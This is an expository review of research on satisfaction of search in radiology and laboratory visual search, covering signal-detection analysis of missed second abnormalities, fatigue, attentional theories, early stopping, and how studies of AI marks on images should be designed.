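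The radiologists also had to turn away from the image to consult the list, which was a practical flaw. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016), in *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*, avoided this by using a spoken checklist to direct the search. Twenty radiologists read 64 digital chest radiographs, half with a test abnormality, both with and without an added nodule. The nodule made them substantially more reluctant to report the other abnormalities (p < 0.001), and the spoken checklist did not reduce this reluctance.

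## The 2015 repeat, in which readers reported less

A year before the spoken-checklist trial, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues had seen the same reluctance to report in *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*. They tested whether the effect they had found with film still occurred with digital images. Twenty radiologists read 64 digital chest radiographs, once with an added nodule and once without. Half showed another abnormality, such as a collapsed lobe, a broken rib or a hernia.

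The nodule did not change how accurately the radiologists detected these other abnormalities (P = .93), but it made the radiologists more reluctant to report them (P < .001). It did not change inspection time either (P = .58), so Berbaum and colleagues concluded that the reluctance was not linked to a shorter search. In the example of the haze at the lung base, the radiologists could tell haze from normal lung equally well with or without a nodule in the other lung, but they wanted stronger evidence before reporting the haze when the nodule was present.

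The accuracy estimates with and without the nodule were almost identical, although a p value of .93 cannot prove that accuracy stayed the same. At the point on the ROC curve with false alarms on 10% of the normal images, readers detected 32.9% of the abnormalities without the nodule and 32.6% with it.

The researchers measured the threshold as the midpoint between how often readers reported an abnormality at their strictest confidence level and how often they did so at their most lenient. By this measure, readers reported 35% of the real abnormalities without the nodule and 29% with it. False reports of anything other than a nodule also fell, from 11.5% to 7.5%.

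The group's reanalysis of its early film studies had already found this reluctance, in the form of stricter thresholds (P < .01), along with a loss of accuracy (P < .01). In 2015, readers were still reluctant but no longer lost accuracy.

### Type I and Type II

Adamo and colleagues credit the 2015 paper with dividing satisfaction of search into two types. In Type I, readers report fewer real abnormalities (fewer hits) but raise as many false alarms as before. In Type II, hits and false alarms both fall because readers have become more reluctant to report anything. The underlying question, whether omissions come from "faulty search or stringent reporting criteria", is much older. It appears in the title of a 1977 paper by Swensson, Hessel and Herman, which is listed in the handbook chapter *Satisfaction of Search in Radiology*.

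An example with invented figures shows why the false alarms matter. Suppose that, without a nodule, readers report haze on 70% of the films that have it and on 20% of the films that do not. An appendix on detection from the National Academies gives the formula for accuracy:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Seventy per cent of the area under the curve lies to the left of a point 0.524 above the middle, so z(70%) is 0.524. In the same way, z(20%) is −0.842. The difference, d′, is 0.524 − (−0.842) = 1.366, or about 1.37.

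Now suppose that adding a nodule lowers the hit rate to 58%, for which z is 0.202. Whether accuracy has fallen depends on what happens to the false alarms:

| Invented case | Hits | False alarms | z(hits) | z(false alarms) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nodule | 70% | 20% | 0.524 | −0.842 | 1.37 |
| Nodule, Type I | 58% | 20% | 0.202 | −0.842 | 1.04 |
| Nodule, Type II | 58% | 12% | 0.202 | −1.175 | 1.38 |

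In both cases with a nodule, readers miss the haze on 42% of the affected films. If false alarms stay at 20%, d′ drops by about a quarter, which means the readers have become worse at telling haze from normal lung. If false alarms fall to 12%, d′ hardly changes, and only the readers' threshold for reporting haze has risen, from 0.84 to 1.17 standard deviations above the average normal film.

The formula assumes that the evidence for haze follows two bell curves of equal width, one for normal films and one for abnormal films. Real readings may not fit that assumption, which is a good reason to collect confidence ratings and draw the whole ROC curve.

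Real results can also mix the two types. Adamo and colleagues describe the effect in the film studies as mainly Type I, although the reanalysis also found a stricter threshold. The film data partly support both descriptions. At the strictest confidence level, the nodule reduced hits from 44% to 39% without significantly changing false alarms, which is the Type I pattern. At the most lenient level, hits fell from 60% to 52% and false alarms from 33% to 25%, as in Type II.

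### Whether a shorter search could look the same

Readers can produce a Type II result by failing to look, so the result does not prove that they saw the abnormality and chose not to report it. A reader who never looks at the lung base will not report haze there, whether the haze is real or imagined. Suppose the reader in the example keeps the same threshold but skips the lung base on one film in six. Hits then fall from 70% to 58%, false alarms from 20% to 17%, and d′ to about 1.2.

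In the 2015 repeat, the nodule reduced hits by about a sixth and false alarms by about a third. Random skipping should have reduced both in the same proportion. A stricter threshold would produce the larger drop in false alarms, because the doubtful reports that a reader holds back are more often wrong than the confident ones.

Early stopping could also produce it, if false alarms tend to come late in the search, as they did in the 1991 timing experiment. Ending the search early would then prevent more false alarms than hits. The equal inspection times in 2015 make this less likely but do not rule it out, because total time includes the time spent on the first find, as Hollingworth and colleagues point out.

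A stricter threshold is still the best explanation of the 2015 result, but it is inferred from readers' reports, and the experiment did not show where they had looked.

### Tired readers

Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern in *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography*, which tested 20 radiologists at or near the end of a working day. The radiologists read 64 chest images with and without an added nodule. The nodule lowered the midpoint for hits from 39% to 33% (P = .004) and for false alarms from 10% to 5% (P = .0003).

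Accuracy again did not change significantly. The conference paper *Does fatigue have any impact on satisfaction of search?* (Krupinski, Schartz and colleagues, 2017) reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.667 with the nodule and 0.679 without it. Inspection time did not change either.

The experiment is much more useful as a repeat of the 2015 result than as evidence about fatigue. Krupinski and colleagues suggested that fatigue may add to satisfaction of search without changing its nature, since fatigue reduces hits more than false alarms. But they tested only tired readers and compared them with readers from an earlier study, so any difference could come from the readers themselves rather than from fatigue. The tired readers' midpoints for hits were in fact slightly higher than the 35% and 29% of the 2015 experiment.

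*Now You See It, But Would You Later?*, a commentary on the chest study, adds that nobody measured how tired each reader was. All of them had worked for at least eight hours, but some may have had a much heavier day than others.

Fatigue had a clearer effect on reading time in trauma CT. In *Effect of fatigue on reading computed tomography examination*, Krupinski, Schartz and colleagues (2017) gave scans of patients with multiple injuries to radiologists who had just finished a day's work, and compared them with rested readers from an earlier study. Rested readers took longer as the number of injuries rose, but tired readers did not. The two groups spent the same time on scans without fractures (P = .493), and their reading times differed most when a scan showed both a major injury and a subtle fracture (P = .0007). The effect on decision thresholds also appeared in this study.

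If a tired reader's total time does not increase with each extra injury, less time is left for the rest of the scan, as expected from early termination. Tired readers were less accurate on subtle fractures (P = .016) but not on obvious injuries. However, Krupinski and colleagues found that fatigue and multiple abnormalities affected detection independently, so the lack of extra time does not show that fatigue worsens satisfaction of search.

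### Why the effect may have changed

Berbaum and colleagues wrote that it was "not clear why" the effect had changed. They suggested that changes in radiology education and practice might be responsible, but their experiment was not designed to test this.

The most obvious difference is the switch from film to screens, but it is hard to see why a screen would stop a nodule from reducing accuracy and still leave readers more reluctant to report. The growing use of CT is a more specific explanation. By 2015, radiologists were using CT and MRI far more than in the early 1990s, often as the first examination. A radiologist who reports a nodule on a chest radiograph may expect the patient to have a CT scan, which would also show whether the faint haze is real, and so has less reason to risk a doubtful report. This could only partly explain the stricter threshold, because the film readers of the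 1990s were stricter too, and it does not explain why accuracy stopped falling.

Training might also matter. In the chest study of tired readers, the threshold moved significantly further among residents, who are still in training, than among faculty. This could reflect how radiologists now learn to read chest images, but it could equally be that a first finding has always affected inexperienced readers more. An experiment at a single date cannot distinguish between these explanations.

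The change may also be due more to differences between the experiments than to radiology. The 2015 readers saw different images from those in the film studies, and they detected fewer of the abnormalities even without a nodule (a midpoint of 35%, against 52% on film). Perhaps the digital set contained harder abnormalities, or ones that a nodule interferes with less. Finding a significant loss of accuracy in one set of experiments and a non-significant loss in another is weak evidence that radiologists have changed.

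The stricter threshold is better supported, having appeared in the 2015 experiment, the spoken-checklist trial, the chest study of tired readers and the trauma CT study. However, largely the same researchers ran all four, and the three chest experiments each used 64 images of the same general kind. A repeat by another laboratory with its own images would be stronger evidence than a fifth experiment from this group.

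### What a study of AI marks has to count

Many experiments on satisfaction of search still measure it by hits alone. In *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023) asked 34 people with breast imaging experience and 42 students to find up to two simulated lesions in each image. Participants detected 52.2% of lesions that appeared alone, but 29.6% of second lesions. Adamo and colleagues took the difference, 22.6 percentage points, as the size of the effect.

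False alarms were also less common on images with two lesions. Among the experienced readers, the rate was 51.4% on images with one lesion and 34.1% on images with two. Part of the drop in hits could therefore come from readers being more reluctant to click. But the instructions alone would reduce false alarms on the two-lesion images, because participants knew that no image had more than two lesions and had no reason to click again once they believed they had found both. The experiment gives good evidence that people miss second lesions, but the hit rates do not show how much of the effect is a loss of accuracy.

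The same problem would arise in a study of AI marks that counted only missed lesions. Suppose radiologists report the unmarked haze on 70% of films when there is no box on the nodule and on 58% when there is one. The hit rate alone would not show whether the box kept them from looking at the lung base or whether they looked at the haze and decided that, next to a boxed nodule, it was too doubtful to mention.

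To tell these apart, the researchers need films without haze, some with a box and some without, to count false alarms, and confidence ratings to trace the ROC curve. They should also record where the radiologists look, because skipping part of a film lowers both hits and false alarms, just as a stricter threshold does. In a 2007 experiment with computer prompts, for example, Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues found signs of a stricter threshold and suggested that it might indicate less visual search (*Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*).

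The researchers also have to count false alarms inside the boxes separately from those elsewhere. A radiologist who accepts a mark on normal tissue raises a false alarm inside the box. If the same radiologist becomes stricter about the rest of the film and raises fewer false alarms there, the total could stay the same, and a Type II effect would look like Type I. The 2015 study avoided a similar confusion by analysing false reports of nodules separately from false reports of other abnormalities.

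The distinction also affects how much harm a mark does. In the chest study of tired readers, the nodule lowered the midpoints for hits by six percentage points and for false alarms by five. If a box had the same effect on 1,000 films, 100 of which showed a second abnormality, radiologists would miss six more abnormalities but raise 45 fewer false alarms. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* describes a similar trade-off in screening, where a stricter threshold mainly excludes women with minimal signs of cancer if readers are recalling many on slight evidence. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the six missed abnormalities are. A box that reduced accuracy would cause extra misses without reducing false alarms.

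## Laboratory experiments on what a found target does to the next search

Psychologists began to study satisfaction of search around 2010, mostly by having students search for letters on a screen. Wolfe gives practical reasons for not using radiologists and medical images. Radiologists are scarce and busy, and $10 an hour is not enough to recruit them. It is hard to establish what a medical image shows, since radiologists may not even agree that a "normal" chest film shows nothing suspicious. Experimenters also cannot choose where a real tumour lies.

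With computer-drawn displays, the experimenter controls every target and can change the display during a search. The Iowa group could compare films with and without a nodule but could not remove the nodule once a reader had found it.

None of the experiments below used simulated software marks, as other laboratory studies have, so anything they imply about AI marks is an inference.

### Ts among Ls

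Fleck, Samei and Mitroff (2010), in *Generalized "satisfaction of search"*, were the first to show the effect outside radiology. Their untrained observers looked for Ts among Ls. Some Ts were dark and conspicuous, while others were pale, like most of the Ls. The main measure was how often observers found a pale T when it was alone and when a dark T was also present.

Observers were more likely to miss the pale T after finding the dark one. Like the radiologists in Iowa, they spent about as long on displays with two targets as on displays with one. According to Adamo and colleagues, the effect also appeared when both targets were pale, so the first target does not have to be conspicuous.

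Across ten experiments, the effect depended on how common each kind of target was, on time pressure and reward, and on how many targets observers expected. Fleck and colleagues concluded that it arises when people think a particular target is unlikely and are under pressure to work efficiently. Both conditions are common in radiology, where faint second abnormalities are rare and case lists are long. Finding one target does not impair the next search by a fixed amount, because experimenters can change the effect without changing what the targets look like.

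Even small differences in the initial instructions can change the measured effect. In an experiment reported in *Great expectations*, people whose instructions led them to expect few targets found both targets on 56.2% of two-target displays, compared with 53.1% for people led to expect more. That difference was not significant, but the difference in the measured size of the effect was. Researchers calculate the effect by comparing how well people find second targets with how well they find targets that appear alone, so a change in how well people find lone targets can look like a change in how finding one target affects the search for another.

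### Memory for the first target

A found target might interfere with the next search because it still attracts attention or because the observer has to remember it. To separate these explanations, Cain and Mitroff (2013), in *Memory for found targets interferes with subsequent performance in multiple-target visual search*, changed the target once the observer had found it. Observers found more of the remaining targets if the first one vanished or turned a colour that set it apart from everything else, but not if a random distractor replaced it.

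If the found target's conspicuousness had been the problem, replacing the T with an L should have helped, because an L doesn't stand out as a target. But the observer still has to remember having dealt with that spot, which is easy when the spot is empty or holds a uniquely coloured letter. Cain and Mitroff concluded that memory load matters more than conspicuousness. The evidence is good but not conclusive, since the new distractor may also draw the observer's eye and cancel some of the benefit of replacing the target.

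In a later experiment that Adamo and colleagues describe, the search ended as soon as the observer found one target, and the same display returned a few displays later with the found target removed. Observers then found the remaining target as often as one that had been alone from the start. The equivalent in radiology would be to cover a reported nodule and read the film again. Adamo and colleagues list blocking out marked abnormalities among the remedies researchers still need to test.

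An AI mark that stays on the screen resembles the coloured target more than the vanished one, because it shows where the nodule is and the radiologist does not have to remember the location. A lasting box could therefore make the haze at the lung base easier to find. But a box does not record what the radiologist decided about the nodule, and a box around normal tissue adds something to judge and perhaps to remember. The memory account therefore does not clearly imply that marks do harm. It suggests that any harm should be greatest when there are many marks or when the radiologist has not yet judged them.

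### A lapse of less than half a second

An attentional blink is a brief failure to detect a second target soon after a first. In the usual demonstration, items flash up one at a time, and people often miss a target that appears 200 to 500 milliseconds after one they have detected. Adamo, Cain and Mitroff (2013), in *Self-Induced Attentional Blink*, looked for the same lapse in people who could move their eyes freely around a display of 25 letters. Adamo's doctoral dissertation, *Grabbing Your Attention* (2016), reports the full results. The 28 participants detected 85.1% of pale Ts that were the only target, but only 69.5% when they had already found a dark T.

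For the two-target displays on which participants had looked at both Ts, the experimenters then measured the time between leaving the dark T and reaching the pale one. Participants detected the pale T less often after a gap of 135 to 405 milliseconds than after about a second. Hurried looks did not explain this, because looks that ended in a miss lasted about as long in both cases. Detection was also better after gaps under 135 milliseconds than after gaps of 135 to 405 milliseconds. Both differences are typical of an attentional blink.

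This is a plausible cause of recognition errors, since it affects targets that people have looked at, but it seems unlikely to explain most of the misses in radiology. The Iowa readers kept searching long after they found the nodule and spent several seconds looking at the abnormalities they missed, by which time a lapse of a few hundred milliseconds should be over. The lapse might recur whenever the reader glances back at the nodule, and the experimenters did measure time from each participant's most recent look at the dark T. But in 2021, Adamo and colleagues were still proposing that researchers look for such a lapse in radiologists.

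Some targets are also hard to detect regardless of any lapse. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, 22 people saw each display twice. They missed a target both times on 17.8% of displays with a dark and a pale T, but on only 4.8% of displays with two dark Ts. If misses were purely random, with a 30% risk on each viewing, people would miss both times on only 9% of displays. A momentary lapse depends on where the eyes happen to go, which can differ between viewings, so it is a poor explanation for repeated misses on the same display.

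Other evidence that finding one target uses up attention does not depend on such precise timing. Adamo and colleagues report that clutter around a lone target did not affect detection, but clutter around a second target did once people had found the first. This effect may matter more for a chest film, where ribs and blood vessels cross the lungs, than a lapse that ends within half a second.

If looking at an AI mark also causes an attentional blink, a radiologist whose eyes keep returning to the box could have one after each look. Misses of unmarked lesions should then cluster in the half-second after each look, which eye tracking could test. This inference is weak because an attentional blink follows the detection of a target, and a radiologist can see a box without detecting anything inside it.

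Each click in the 2013 experiment also left a mark, a blue circle that showed participants which target they had already found, but they still missed second targets. The circle was only 0.3 degrees across, on letters 1.3 degrees wide, so it probably stood out much less than the recoloured targets that helped people in Cain and Mitroff's experiment. A mark may have to be conspicuous to reduce the load on memory, but conspicuous marks are also more likely to attract the eyes.

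### Targets that resemble each other

Biggs and colleagues (2015) tested perceptual set with data from *Airport Scanner*, a phone game in which players look for forbidden items in X-rayed luggage. The game has dozens of kinds of target, which matters because people who see the same two kinds of T for an hour may stay ready for both. The researchers compared how often experienced players found each item when it was the only one in the bag and when they had already found another.

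Detection was 19.2 percentage points lower after players found a different item, but only 6.5 points lower after they found an identical one. The drop was slightly smaller for items of the same colour (14.7 points) than for items of different colours (17.4). Category made a larger difference. Among items of the same colour, the drop was 12.6 points if both had to do with guns or both with explosives, and 18.8 points otherwise. Players were even more likely to find bullets after finding a gun, although bullets differ from guns in size and shape.

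Finding one target therefore seems to prepare people to notice related items as well as ones that look alike. Adamo and colleagues point out that perceptual set cannot fully explain missed second targets, because people miss them even when they are identical to the first. The game recorded only taps, so the data cannot show whether players never looked at the unrelated items or looked at them without recognizing them. As of 2021, no one had systematically varied the similarity of targets while tracking eye movements.

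If perceptual set applies to AI marks, a box around a nodule should make the radiologist better at finding another nodule than at finding haze. Reassurance from a nodule detector should have the opposite effect, because the lack of a second box is evidence only about nodules. An experiment could help separate the two effects by including unmarked lesions of the kind the software looks for and of other kinds. But if both effects occur, they could partly cancel out, so similar miss rates for nodules and haze would not show that the mark was harmless.

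### Expecting nothing more

In *“Satisfaction” in search*, Stothart and Brockmole (2019) sometimes interrupted people who had just found a target to ask whether they expected another. According to Adamo and colleagues, those who tended to expect a second target searched for longer after the first, and those who did not expect one missed more. An earlier experiment had also found that people who gave up sooner after finding the first target missed more second targets, even after allowing for how well they sustained attention in a separate task.

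These results partly revive the early-termination explanation. Cain and colleagues tracked people's eyes in 2013 and found that hardly anyone stopped immediately after finding a target, but some people may still stop too soon. However, a low expectation of finding a second target may be a result of poor detection rather than its cause. A person who is bad at spotting pale Ts will find fewer second targets, may conclude that they are rare, and may then stop sooner. The experiments by Fleck and colleagues, in which expectations about the number of targets affected the size of the effect, are better evidence that expectation itself matters.

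An AI mark could raise or lower a radiologist's expectation of finding another lesion. The lack of a second box may reassure the radiologist, but if the only box surrounds a probable cancer, the radiologist may look harder for signs that it has spread. These are inferences, but an experiment could test whether expectations matter by showing readers identical marks and telling them different miss rates for the software. If the readers' own miss rates then differ, the appearance of the box cannot be the only cause.

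### The attentional template theory

Adamo and colleagues tried to combine these findings in their attentional template theory. An attentional template is an active mental representation of what a person is looking for, and it draws attention to things that match it. People who have searched for the same kind of target many times can keep the template in long-term memory, where it takes up little of the capacity they need for searching. Adamo and colleagues propose that finding a target brings the template back into working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently using.

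The found target then becomes the template, which biases the search towards similar things and so accounts for perceptual set. Keeping it in working memory uses capacity that the searcher needs to recognise another target, which is the mechanism that resource depletion lacked. The template also fades with time, so people who keep searching should get better at finding second targets, whatever they look like. On this account, people who stop early miss more partly because they have searched only while the template was still interfering.

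The researchers who proposed the attentional template theory called it "largely untested" in 2021. Adamo and Schmidt (2024), in *The Attentional Template Theory of Multiple-target Search Errors*, have since reported three behavioural experiments and one that recorded brain activity, all using Ts and Ls. People missed the second target more often when it differed from the first in shape and rotation. The P300, a brain response that accompanies the recognition of a target, was also smaller when the two targets were dissimilar.

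However, the similarity effect appeared in searches lasting one second or less. This fits a template that fades, but it limits what the theory can explain in radiology. If the bias is gone after a second, it cannot explain why a reader misses an abnormality they first look at ten seconds after finding the nodule. The theory also doesn't explain why a first find made readers more reluctant to report anything else in the 2015 repeat, or why minor fractures interfered with the detection of other injuries when serious ones did not. And because it applies only after a person has found something, it does not cover harm from the mere presence of another target, which Adamo and colleagues leave to future work.

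The theory is based on template experiments, in which people typically see a picture of an item before they search. They then find matching targets more easily but are also distracted by matching non-targets. An AI box that is on the film from the start might work in the same way, by showing the radiologist an example of a nodule before the search begins. If so, a mark could bias the search even if the radiologist hasn't found anything.

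### Misses that the eyes never reached

The greatest difficulty in applying these experiments to radiology is that a larger share of the laboratory misses were targets people never looked at. According to Adamo, participants in the eye-tracking study by Cain and colleagues never looked at 55.2% of the second targets they missed, compared with 8% for the chest films in Samuel's experiment. The share of laboratory misses in which people did look at the target is less clear, with estimates of around 20% in the dissertation and around 50% in the 2021 review by Adamo and colleagues. Even the higher estimate is well below the share among Samuel's radiologists.

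Adamo and colleagues suggest two reasons. Radiologists know where abnormalities tend to occur, while the Ts can be anywhere, so radiologists are more likely to look in the right place. And a T is easy to tell from an L once a person looks at it, while an abnormality may be hard to tell from normal anatomy even after a long look.

Students in the laboratory often miss targets they never looked at, so anything that steers the eyes or ends the search early may affect them more than it affects radiologists reading chest films. Contrast studies of the abdomen are an exception, because radiologists reading them did neglect the regions without contrast. If an AI box draws the eyes as contrast does, the laboratory experiments could be a better guide to the effects of AI marks than to the effects of added nodules.

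Researchers can narrow the gap by making the displays harder to interpret. Hollingworth and colleagues replaced the letters with semi-transparent faces hidden in photographs of cluttered natural scenes, and tested again whether people stop searching too soon.

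## Evidence that readers do stop early

*Satisfaction of Search from Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Computed Tomography* (2013), by Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues, provides the best evidence that radiologists shorten a search after a first find. Readers spent about 9 seconds longer on the slices with an added nodule and about 12 seconds less on the rest, with no significant change in total time. Eighteen residents and fellows read 70 chest CT examinations, each both with and without added nodules. Half the examinations contained subtle native abnormalities of various kinds. Fourteen other residents and fellows then read a second set, which included more conspicuous native abnormalities.

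Readers missed more native abnormalities when the nodules were present, but they also raised fewer false alarms. The area under the ROC curve did not change, so accuracy did not measurably fall.

This result casts doubt on how Berbaum's group interpreted the same pattern in its 2015 repeat with chest radiographs. The group concluded that a shorter search was not responsible because total time was unchanged, but the CT readers searched the rest of the scan less even though their total time was also unchanged. However, skipping parts of an image should reduce accuracy slightly, so a stricter threshold probably contributed in both experiments.

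Berbaum and colleagues compared the CT result to the neglect they had seen in contrast studies of the abdomen. They measured the reduction in viewing time on slices without abnormalities. Readers probably also hurried over the slices with native abnormalities, but that is an inference.

The lost time also doesn't necessarily mean that readers felt satisfied. If they allowed roughly the same time for every scan, the extra 9 seconds on the nodule left less time for the rest of the scan. An AI mark that takes time to judge could have the same effect, even if it turns out to surround normal tissue. A mark that the radiologist can accept or dismiss at a glance would take much less time from the rest of the image.

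Not every first abnormality has this effect on CT. *Multiple diagnostic task performance in CT examination of the chest* (2013) describes the reverse experiment, in which 15 residents and fellows looked for subtle nodules in scans with and without other abnormalities. The other abnormalities produced no satisfaction of search effect, although Samuel's group had found that they reduced the detection of nodules on film. Perhaps readers of chest CT look for nodules so routinely that other findings do not distract them, but neither experiment tested this.

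### Faint faces in a forest

Hollingworth and colleagues wanted a task that untrained people could do but that was more like reading a medical image than finding Ts among Ls is. Letters stand apart from their background, so a person can check them one by one and know when none are left. In the new task, people searched photographs of forests and jungles for grey, semi-transparent faces with blurred edges. A computer program placed faint faces where the background closely resembled them, and conspicuous faces where it resembled them less.

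The researchers made three versions of each of 36 scenes: one with a conspicuous face and a faint face, one with only the conspicuous face, and one with only the faint face. Each observer saw one version of each scene, along with 12 other scenes that had a single conspicuous face and 12 that had none. When observers found a face, they clicked on it, rated their confidence and said whether it looked happy or angry. They then resumed searching until they chose to end the trial. They had 30 minutes for all 60 scenes.

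The 60 untrained observers found 95% of the conspicuous faces, whether or not a faint one was present. They found 58.3% of the faint faces that appeared alone, but only 48.1% of those that appeared with a conspicuous face (p < .001). At a congress in Vienna in 2023, 18 radiologists took a shorter version of the test with 30 scenes. They found 68.5% of the faint faces that appeared alone and 50.0% of those that appeared with a conspicuous face (p = .005).

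Little evidence suggests that observers had simply become more reluctant to report. If they had, they should have been more confident, on average, about the faint faces they still reported. But the untrained observers' confidence was nearly the same for faint faces beside a conspicuous one (3.47 out of 5) as for faint faces alone (3.35). False alarms were too rare to provide much evidence. These observers clicked on empty background in 4.6% of the scenes with one face and 3.2% of those with two.

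### Correcting the count

The 48.1% includes scenes on which observers found the faint face first, before the conspicuous face could have satisfied them. Excluding such scenes, as laboratory researchers often do, exaggerates the effect, because the faint faces that people find first tend to be easy ones. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, calculated how large the exaggeration should be.

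They calculated what the usual count would give if finding one target had no effect on the search for the other. Let p be the rate at which people find the faint target when it is alone. Let s be the proportion of double finds in which they find the conspicuous target first. The expected rate is then:

expected rate = (p × s) / (p × s + 1 − p)

For the untrained observers, p is 0.583. They found both faces on 46.7% of the two-face scenes, and found the conspicuous one first on 41.1%, so s is 41.1 / 46.7, or 0.88.

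Imagine 1,000 two-face scenes on which observers find the conspicuous face. If this had no effect on the search for the faint face, they would find the faint face on 583 scenes and miss it on 417. They would find the conspicuous face first on 88% of the 583, which is 513. The usual count excludes the other 70, leaving 513 finds and 417 misses:

513 / (513 + 417) = 0.552

Hollingworth and colleagues calculated that the usual count would therefore give a rate of 55.4%, not 58%, even if there were no effect. The observed rate was 46.2%, which is significantly lower (p = .003). The way of counting explains about 3 points of the apparent 12-point drop, leaving 9. For the radiologists, the expected rate was 66.3% and the observed rate was 47.4% (p = .013).

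The correction makes a larger difference when people often find the harder target first. Becker and colleagues applied it to two of their own experiments, in which a total of 59 students looked for Ts and Os. The usual count showed a significant effect in both experiments, but the corrected count showed no significant effect in either. They also reanalysed an experiment with dark and pale Ts, where the correction reduced the effect from 1.63 to 0.95 standard deviations but left it significant.

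Many figures from earlier laboratory experiments are therefore probably too large. In the attentional-blink experiment, for instance, the researchers excluded displays on which people found the pale T first, so some of the drop in detection comes from that exclusion.

The 1994 Iowa experiment on simulated trauma patients is more vulnerable to this bias than the 1990 chest experiment, which included every film. Becker and colleagues note that the 1994 effect became significant only when the researchers limited the analysis to the 85% of cases in which readers had reported the added fracture. Readers had probably detected the target fracture in most of the excluded cases, so leaving these out would make detection look worse, and the experiment is weaker evidence for satisfaction of search than its significant result suggests.

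### Shorter searches within equal totals

Hollingworth and colleagues then compared how long the untrained observers searched before giving up. Observers who missed a lone faint face searched for 16.5 seconds on average. Those who found the conspicuous face but missed the faint one beside it searched for 12.8 seconds (p < .001). These figures exclude the time observers spent reporting the face they had found.

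The difference disappears if the reporting time is included, because the whole trial lasted 16.9 seconds in both cases. An experimenter who compared only these totals would have concluded that finding a face had no effect on when people stopped searching. The equal totals in the 1991 film experiment could have hidden a shorter search in the same way.

However, subtracting the reporting time may overstate the effect, because the scene stayed on the screen while observers answered questions about the face they had found. They could have used some of those four seconds to look for another face.

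A programming error left the radiologists' reporting times unrecorded, so their times for each scene include reporting. They still spent less time on scenes where they found the conspicuous face and missed the faint one (21.2 seconds) than on scenes where they missed a lone faint face (31.9 seconds, p = .016). If they took as long to report a face as the untrained observers did, they spent about 17.5 of the 21.2 seconds searching.

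It is less clear how many of the misses the shorter search caused. Untrained observers who found a lone faint face did so after 7.6 seconds on average, well before people usually gave up. Stopping at 12.8 seconds would therefore make them miss only the faces that took longer to find. The shorter search could explain the whole drop from 58.3% to 48.1% only if about one in six of the lone faint faces that observers found took longer than 12.8 seconds. That is plausible, but the published averages do not show how many did.

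### Observers who kept searching

The untrained observers differed widely in how long they searched after finding a conspicuous face, from 2.4 to 21.2 seconds. Hollingworth and colleagues measured this on scenes with no second face, so the measurement could not depend on whether an observer found one. Observers who searched longer on these scenes found more of the faint faces on two-face scenes (r = .54, p < .001) and showed a smaller satisfaction of search effect (r = −.32, p = .014).

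The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. Search time after the first find shares 29% of its variation with the detection of faint faces, but only 10% with the size of the satisfaction of search effect. The weaker correlation is more relevant because the size of the effect compares each observer's performance with and without the conspicuous face. Observers who search patiently would be expected to find more faint faces whether or not a conspicuous one was present.

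Even the weaker correlation does not isolate early termination, because the measure does not separate people who are always hasty from those who become hasty after finding something. An observer who stops searching five seconds after finding a face may stop just as quickly after finding nothing.

The direction of causation is also uncertain, because people who are bad at spotting faint faces may learn to stop sooner. Experimenters could test whether stopping early causes the misses by keeping the scene on the screen for a fixed time after the first find and varying that time. If early stopping is the cause, the satisfaction of search effect should shrink as the time increases.

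### Whether radiologists would stop for the same reasons

The mix of scenes gave observers a good reason to stop searching once they had found a conspicuous face. Each untrained observer saw 36 scenes with a conspicuous face, 12 of which also had a faint one, and 24 scenes without a conspicuous face, 12 of which had a faint one. A faint face was therefore present in a third of the scenes with a conspicuous face, but in half of those without one. The radiologists' scenes had the same proportions.

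The instructions did not mention these odds, but observers could have learned them during the task. In the practice scenes, which came with feedback, a faint face was also less likely when there was a conspicuous one. An observer who noticed this would have been right to search for less time after finding a face, whether or not they felt satisfied.

In a hospital, by contrast, finding one abnormality may make a second more likely. A patient with one broken bone after a car crash is more likely than most patients to have another, and a cancer in the lung may be a sign of others. The experiment does not show whether radiologists would still stop early in such cases. An AI's box around a harmless calcified nodule might therefore be more likely to end the search than a box around a probable cancer.

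The time limit may also have encouraged early stopping. Hollingworth and colleagues allowed an average of 30 seconds per scene, following the 1995 eye-tracking study. The untrained observers used 18.6 seconds, so the limit probably put little pressure on them. The radiologists used 26.9 seconds, and one of them ran over the total allowance by four minutes. Hollingworth and colleagues suggest that time pressure might explain why the effect was larger in the radiologists. Radiologists in hospitals also work under time pressure, but they can usually spend longer on a difficult case.

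The radiologists' results are promising but imprecise. Hollingworth and colleagues had calculated that they needed about 40 participants to detect the effect reliably, and they treat the 18 radiologists as a supplement to the main experiment. Each radiologist saw only six scenes with a lone faint face and six with both faces, so the drop from 68.5% to 50.0% amounts to about one face per radiologist. Of the 17 radiologists who described their experience, nine were residents.

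When looking for a face among trees, the radiologists also could not use their knowledge of where abnormalities tend to appear. They may have stopped early because they had no routine for searching a forest. On the other hand, a forest is like dense breast tissue in that it is hard to know when one has searched it completely. Hollingworth and colleagues think this uncertainty may be one reason they found early stopping when experiments with letters often had not.

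The results must also be reconciled with the eye-tracking studies of chest films, in which radiologists had usually looked at the abnormalities they missed. Hollingworth and colleagues did not track eye movements, so their observers may have never looked at the faint faces they missed, or may have looked without recognising them. Early stopping could contribute to both kinds of miss. A radiologist might glance at the haze at the lung base, move on, and need a second look to recognise it. If finding the nodule ends the search before that second look, eye tracking would record a recognition error, even though a longer search might have prevented it.

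## Inattentional blindness in expert readers

Radiologists can also miss a large, clearly visible object because it has nothing to do with what they are looking for. In the best-known demonstration of inattentional blindness (Simons and Chabris, 1999), people watched a ball game and counted one team's passes. About half did not notice an actor in a gorilla suit walking through the middle of the game.

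In *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules, and put a picture of a gorilla in the last one. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule and, according to Wolfe, extended over five slices. Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) did not report it. All 25 people without medical training who did the same task missed it too.

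Eye tracking showed that more than half of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it. Most of the missed abnormalities in the chest-film experiments were also within the area that readers searched.

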